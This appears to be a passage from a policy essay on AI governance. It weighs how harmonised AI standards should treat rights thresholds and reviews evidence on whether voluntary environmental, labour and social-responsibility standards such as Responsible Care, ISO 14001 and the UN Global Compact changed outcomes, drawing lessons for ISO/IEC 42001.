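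Ho-Dac, a law professor and volunteer member of France's AI standards committee, replies that leaving rights out would be worse, because many of the dangers of high-risk AI are to people's rights. A risk management standard that ignored rights could lead the hiring company to check its software for crashes and security breaches but not for discrimination. Ho-Dac thinks standards would support the law rather than replace it, and would make engineers more aware of rights they might otherwise never consider.

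The Commission adds that elected institutions keep some control. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a listed standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw it. If the Commission judges a finished standard inadequate, it can also consider writing its own specifications.

Ho-Dac is right that standards cannot avoid the subject, but this does not settle who should choose the thresholds. Under the Commission's checklist for reviewers, a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. Drafters can satisfy both conditions for a log of past rankings. For bias, they would have to either state how large a gap is acceptable, which interprets discrimination law, or let the company choose the number.

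The second option is safer if the standard also requires the hiring company to record its threshold and reasons where an authority can examine them. A regulator or court could then reject the threshold without overturning the standard. But if nobody checks these records, the company could set a lenient threshold, meet it, and gain a legal presumption in its favour.

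## What older social responsibility standards changed in practice

A certificate or a good disclosure score does not show whether anyone is better off. Researchers have barely begun to measure this for AI guidelines, but they have studied voluntary environmental standards for more than 25 years. Much of that research comes from the United States, where large factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987.

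### How an outcome study works

Economists can estimate the effect of a voluntary standard by comparing changes among adopters with changes among similar non-adopters, a method called difference-in-differences. In a hypothetical example, factories that adopt a standard cut their average emissions from 100 tonnes to 80 over five years. Similar factories that don't adopt it cut theirs from 100 to 85 over the same years, because equipment improves and the law gets stricter. The adopters would probably have reached about 85 without the standard, so its estimated effect is 5 tonnes, not 20.

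Companies that join a voluntary standard are hard to compare with those that don't, because their reasons for joining often affect their emissions too. A company that has already ordered cleaner equipment may join because it expects to look good, and the standard then gets credit for cuts that came from the equipment. A company with a poor record may join to repair its reputation, and could still be dirtier than its competitors afterwards even if the standard helped.

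Researchers have several partial remedies. They can compare each factory with its own past, which removes the effect of differences that stay constant, such as location. They can match each adopter with non-adopters of the same size and industry. They can also look for an "instrument", something that makes a company more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect its emissions. Good instruments are rare, and researchers often have to defend them by argument because no test can fully confirm them.

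### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

The US chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989, when the industry's reputation was still suffering from the leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify by how much. Companies assessed themselves each year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

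King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and branch of the industry. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions.

The companies that joined were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than their competitors in the same industry. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members. Some estimates showed them improving more slowly, but the gap was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own past. That test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it is weak evidence either way. The safest reading is that the programme did not speed up its members' progress.

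The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a before-and-after chart would have given a very different impression. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the general improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme affected non-members too, and comparing them with members understates what it did for the industry as a whole. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

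Later research on pollution found worse results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, using instrumental variables to account for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme.

The same two researchers got a more favourable result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) lists it among the studies that found an improvement. The two results are compatible, because explosions are sudden, expensive and widely reported, which gives managers their own reasons to follow advice on preventing them, while routine emissions attract much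 less attention.

The programme also seems to have helped its members' reputations. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, then less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. King and Lenox had pointed out that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by influencing public perceptions without fixing the underlying problem.

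### What happened when audits became compulsory

From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to get certified by an outside auditor. This was close to a natural experiment, since an existing programme gained the feature that critics had said it lacked.

*"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) cites a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, which reported that members began to pollute less than non-members once the audits started. The published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. This result held under a variety of statistical models. Citing the draft as proof that audits work therefore means relying on a finding that was dropped before publication.

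Accidents followed the same pattern. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared 1,136 facilities over the same 15 years and found no significant effect of certification. Serious accidents are rare, so a study of this size could miss a modest improvement. Still, the two results together count against the idea that adding an auditor is enough to fix a weak programme.

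### ISO 14001 and pollution

Of the older standards, ISO 14001 is the most similar to ISO/IEC 42001, because it too lets an organisation choose its own targets. By 2005, setting up an ISO 14001 system and having it audited initially cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, so adopting the standard was a more serious commitment than signing a list of principles.

The best-known favourable result comes from *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), which analysed more than 3,000 US facilities that the Clean Air Act treats as major sources of pollution. It found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after controlling for each facility's earlier emissions and record of obeying the law, and adjusting for the decision to join.

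*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a companion paper on legal compliance by Potoski and Prakash, studied 3,709 facilities, of which 151 had a certificate. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each facility spent in breach of air pollution rules. The figure was 11.4% for certified facilities and 12.5% for the rest, a difference of about four days a year. After adjusting for which facilities chose to join, they estimated that certification reduced the time in breach by about 25 days a year.

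Most of this estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustment. The model estimates that the certified facilities would have done considerably worse without the standard, which is plausible because those with middling records were the most likely to join. But the margin of error runs from roughly four to 52 days. The raw percentages also conflict with the paper's summary table, which gives 11.4% as the average for all facilities. That average can't be right if the uncertified facilities, 96% of the sample, averaged 12.5%.

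Other studies disagree with one another:

- *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, on thousands of US factories, found that the standard attracted cleaner companies and that they improved further after adopting it.
- A Swedish comparison of 66 certified and 50 uncertified manufacturers over 12 years found no significant difference in any of six environmental areas.
- Dahlström and colleagues (2003) found that certification did not improve British facilities' record with regulators.

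The US result comes from *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*. Responsible Care, by contrast, drew in dirtier companies. For Sweden, *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* suggests that certification helped with energy use and waste, while uncertified firms did better on air emissions. With 116 firms, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Darnall and Kim (2012), in *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements?*, likewise divide the earlier literature into optimists and sceptics, with respectable studies on both sides.

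Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between countries. Potoski and Prakash (2014) argue in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* that the standard's effect depends on how strict a country's own environmental rules are. If so, even a sound study of one country is a poor guide to another.

### Certified companies that do not follow the standard

An average can also hide differences between certified facilities. Aravind and Christmann (2011) found no significant difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified facilities overall. But certified facilities that had carried out the standard's requirements well performed better than uncertified ones, while those that had carried them out badly performed about the same as uncertified ones.

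This is decoupling measured by its results. It also explains how studies can disagree about whether ISO 14001 works, if their samples contain different shares of careful implementers. However, the choice problem also applies to how well a facility implements the standard. A facility with good managers will probably implement it well and would probably have polluted less even without it, so the managers may be the reason for the better performance.

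Customers seem to affect which group a company falls into. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that certified firms in China chose how far to comply based on their customers' preferences, monitoring and expected penalties. The firms' own capabilities also mattered. A buyer who asks only for a certificate may therefore get a supplier that does not fully follow the standard. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, on companies in Greece, also holds that outside pressure influences how deeply a firm adopts the standard, but proposes that the relationship may not be linear.

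### The UN Global Compact

The Global Compact resembles an AI ethics declaration more than a management standard. A company needs only a letter from its chief executive to join, and until 2009 it could go four years without filing the required report before the Compact removed it.

The Compact's founders intended it to work this way. John Ruggie, who did most to design it, described its core as "a learning forum", in which good practices would drive out bad ones through dialogue and openness. UN inspectors complained that it lacked adequate entry criteria and effective monitoring, according to Common Dreams (2011). The Compact replied that it had excluded more than 2,000 companies, but a company can avoid removal by filing a report, whatever it contains.

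Berliner and Prakash tested the idea on 2,950 large US companies, 42 of them members, between 2000 and 2010. They used ratings that analysts had compiled for investors. These list "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a written human rights policy, and "concerns", such as hazardous waste, substantial emissions and labour controversies among suppliers. Earlier research by Chatterji and colleagues had found that the environmental concerns tracked companies' real pollution, but the strengths did not.

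After joining, companies gained about one more strength and about half a concern more than non-members did over the same period. Berliner and Prakash read this as members taking cheap, visible steps while avoiding expensive ones. The result for concerns held when they matched each member with five non-members of similar size and profits.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate rests on 42 companies, and joining the Compact may attract journalists and campaigners who then uncover existing problems, though Berliner and Prakash tested for this and found no sign of extra scrutiny. Their instrument, the number of companies in the same industry that had already joined, produced effects several times larger than their other methods did. An industry in which many companies join may be facing a scandal, so the instrument is probably less valid than they argue.

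Even with these doubts, the study does not support the view that membership improved conduct. It also shows that the answer can easily depend on what is measured. Bernhagen and Mitchell (2010) had found that, among the world's 2,000 largest companies, Compact members were more likely to have human rights policies, but members could have such policies without behaving any better.

### Labour codes and factory audits

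Factories do not have to file a yearly count of unpaid overtime or locked fire exits, so researchers studying working conditions have had to rely much more on records from buyers and auditors.

*Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) used Nike's own audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries and found that monitoring alone had produced limited results. Conditions improved considerably more where Nike also helped suppliers address the causes of poor conditions, such as bad scheduling that led to excessive overtime. The data came from Nike, whose programme was being judged, though a company has little reason to hand over records that make its programme look weak.

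Audits can also miss dangers that a visitor ought to notice. In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind locked exits. The factory had received an SA8000 certificate a few weeks earlier. One disaster cannot show how often auditors fail, but the standard's wording was not the problem, since SA8000 is strict on safety.

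After US companies joined the Global Compact, their human rights ratings worsened more than their environmental ratings did. The human rights ratings cover labour, but also relations with indigenous peoples and operations in Burma, so they are only a rough guide to what happened to workers.

### Which design features go with real change

| Programme | Who checks | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The company itself | No faster fall in pollution; probably fewer accidents |
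| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors | No detectable further gain |
| ISO 14001 | Usually outside auditors | Mixed; better where companies implement it well |
| UN Global Compact | Nobody | More good policies and more serious concerns |
| EPA's 33/50 programme | Public emissions data | Participants cut toxic emissions more than others |
| US nuclear operators' institute | The institute, backed by a regulator | Lower accident risk, according to a detailed case study |

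Outside audits are the most highly regarded feature of voluntary programmes, but the evidence for them is weaker than it once seemed. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists third-party checks among the habits of successful programmes. Comparing ISO 14001 with early Responsible Care supports this, but the two differ in many other ways. The cleaner test, within Responsible Care, found no effect. Perhaps the auditors were checking management practices that had little to do with emissions.

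The case for sanctions is stronger, though it rests on few examples. After the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects its members. It twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a plant, and the regulator shut one plant down. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox, who cite this work, note that the institute had few members and that they hardly competed with one another, so its success may not carry over to an industry whose companies compete.

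Measurable targets help because companies cannot meet them with token measures. The EPA's 33/50 programme named particular chemicals and asked companies to cut their releases by 33% and then 50%. A participant could not meet those targets by saving office paper, which King and Lenox thought might have been enough under Responsible Care's pollution code.

Public reporting works only if the reports contain information that outsiders can compare. The emissions register contained such information, but the Global Compact's progress reports mostly described commitments and management systems, as the Compact acknowledged in its own review in 2008. Pressure from buyers can lead companies that are certified only on paper to put the required system into practice, but the Chinese evidence suggests that this depends on buyers who check.

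Here is how the main AI documents compare:

| AI document | Outside audit | Penalty | Public reporting by companies | Measured outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ethics guidelines | No | No | No | No |
| OECD AI Principles | No | No | No | No |
| NIST framework | No | No | No | Company chooses its own |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | If the company wants a certificate | Loss of the certificate | No | Company chooses its own |
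| OECD due diligence guidance | Optional | Possible critical statement after a complaint | Recommended | Company chooses its own |

The EU and OECD principles have the same basic design as the Global Compact but involve even less reporting, so there is little reason to expect them to achieve more. The record of ISO 14001 suggests that ISO/IEC 42001 will have a modest average benefit at most, concentrated in companies that take it seriously. None of the five sets a numerical target for harm.

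### How far the comparison with AI holds

Pollution is easier to measure than the harm AI does, but the difference is smaller than people tend to assume. King and Lenox had to decide how to add a pound of arsenic to a pound of rubbing alcohol. They used the EPA's thresholds for reporting spills, which treat arsenic as 5,000 times more toxic. Two other toxicity scales agreed only loosely with theirs, but they still got a usable answer because every plant reported the same chemicals in the same units.

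AI companies report nothing comparable. Someone studying the hiring software would need to know how many qualified applicants it turned away, and usually neither the software company nor the employer has that figure. The harm also happens at the customer's office, where a certified developer may have little influence, whereas a chemical plant's emissions come from its own site.

AI products also change quickly. A chemical plant may make the same product by the same process for a decade, so its emissions in 1990 and 1996 are roughly comparable. If the hiring company replaces its underlying model twice a year, a drop in bias after certification might come entirely from the new model.

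Finding a comparison group is harder still. Berliner and Prakash had nearly 3,000 non-members to choose from, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and most of them have signed the same promises. There are more small companies, but a certified hiring product and an uncertified one may both run on the same developer's model. If the developer improved that model, both products would improve, and certification would appear to have made no difference even if it had prompted the change.

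AI is easier to study than pollution in one respect, because researchers can rerun old software if a copy was saved, while a factory's past emissions can't be measured again. Suppose 40 companies that sell hiring software get certified, 40 similar ones do not, and all of them keep the version they sold a year earlier. A researcher could test the old and new versions on the same 10,000 pairs of applications, identical except for the applicant's age. If the average gap between older and younger applicants fell from 10 points to 6 in the certified products and from 10 to 7 in the others, the estimated effect of certification would be a 1-point reduction. The companies would still have chosen whether to get certified, which could bias the estimate, but the researcher would have a real outcome measured the same way for all of them.

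The size of the effects found for older standards can't be assumed for AI. A figure like 25 fewer days a year in breach of air pollution rules has no bearing on hiring software. But the problem of who joins also applies to AI standards, because it comes from the standards being voluntary.

The split between strengths and concerns probably applies to AI too. Most AI disclosure surveys count whether companies have published principles, formed a committee or written a policy, all of which are easier than delaying a product. The Global Compact's record suggests that these counts could keep rising while the harm stays the same or grows.

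The dependence on public data may matter most. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many industries, because few have to publish figures as detailed as the chemical industry's. Congress required companies to report those figures after Bhopal, and the register was already running when Responsible Care began, so researchers had measurements from before and after the programme's launch. For ISO/IEC 42001, equivalent measurements would have to start before most companies are certified. Few companies hold a certificate yet, so there is still time to collect this data.
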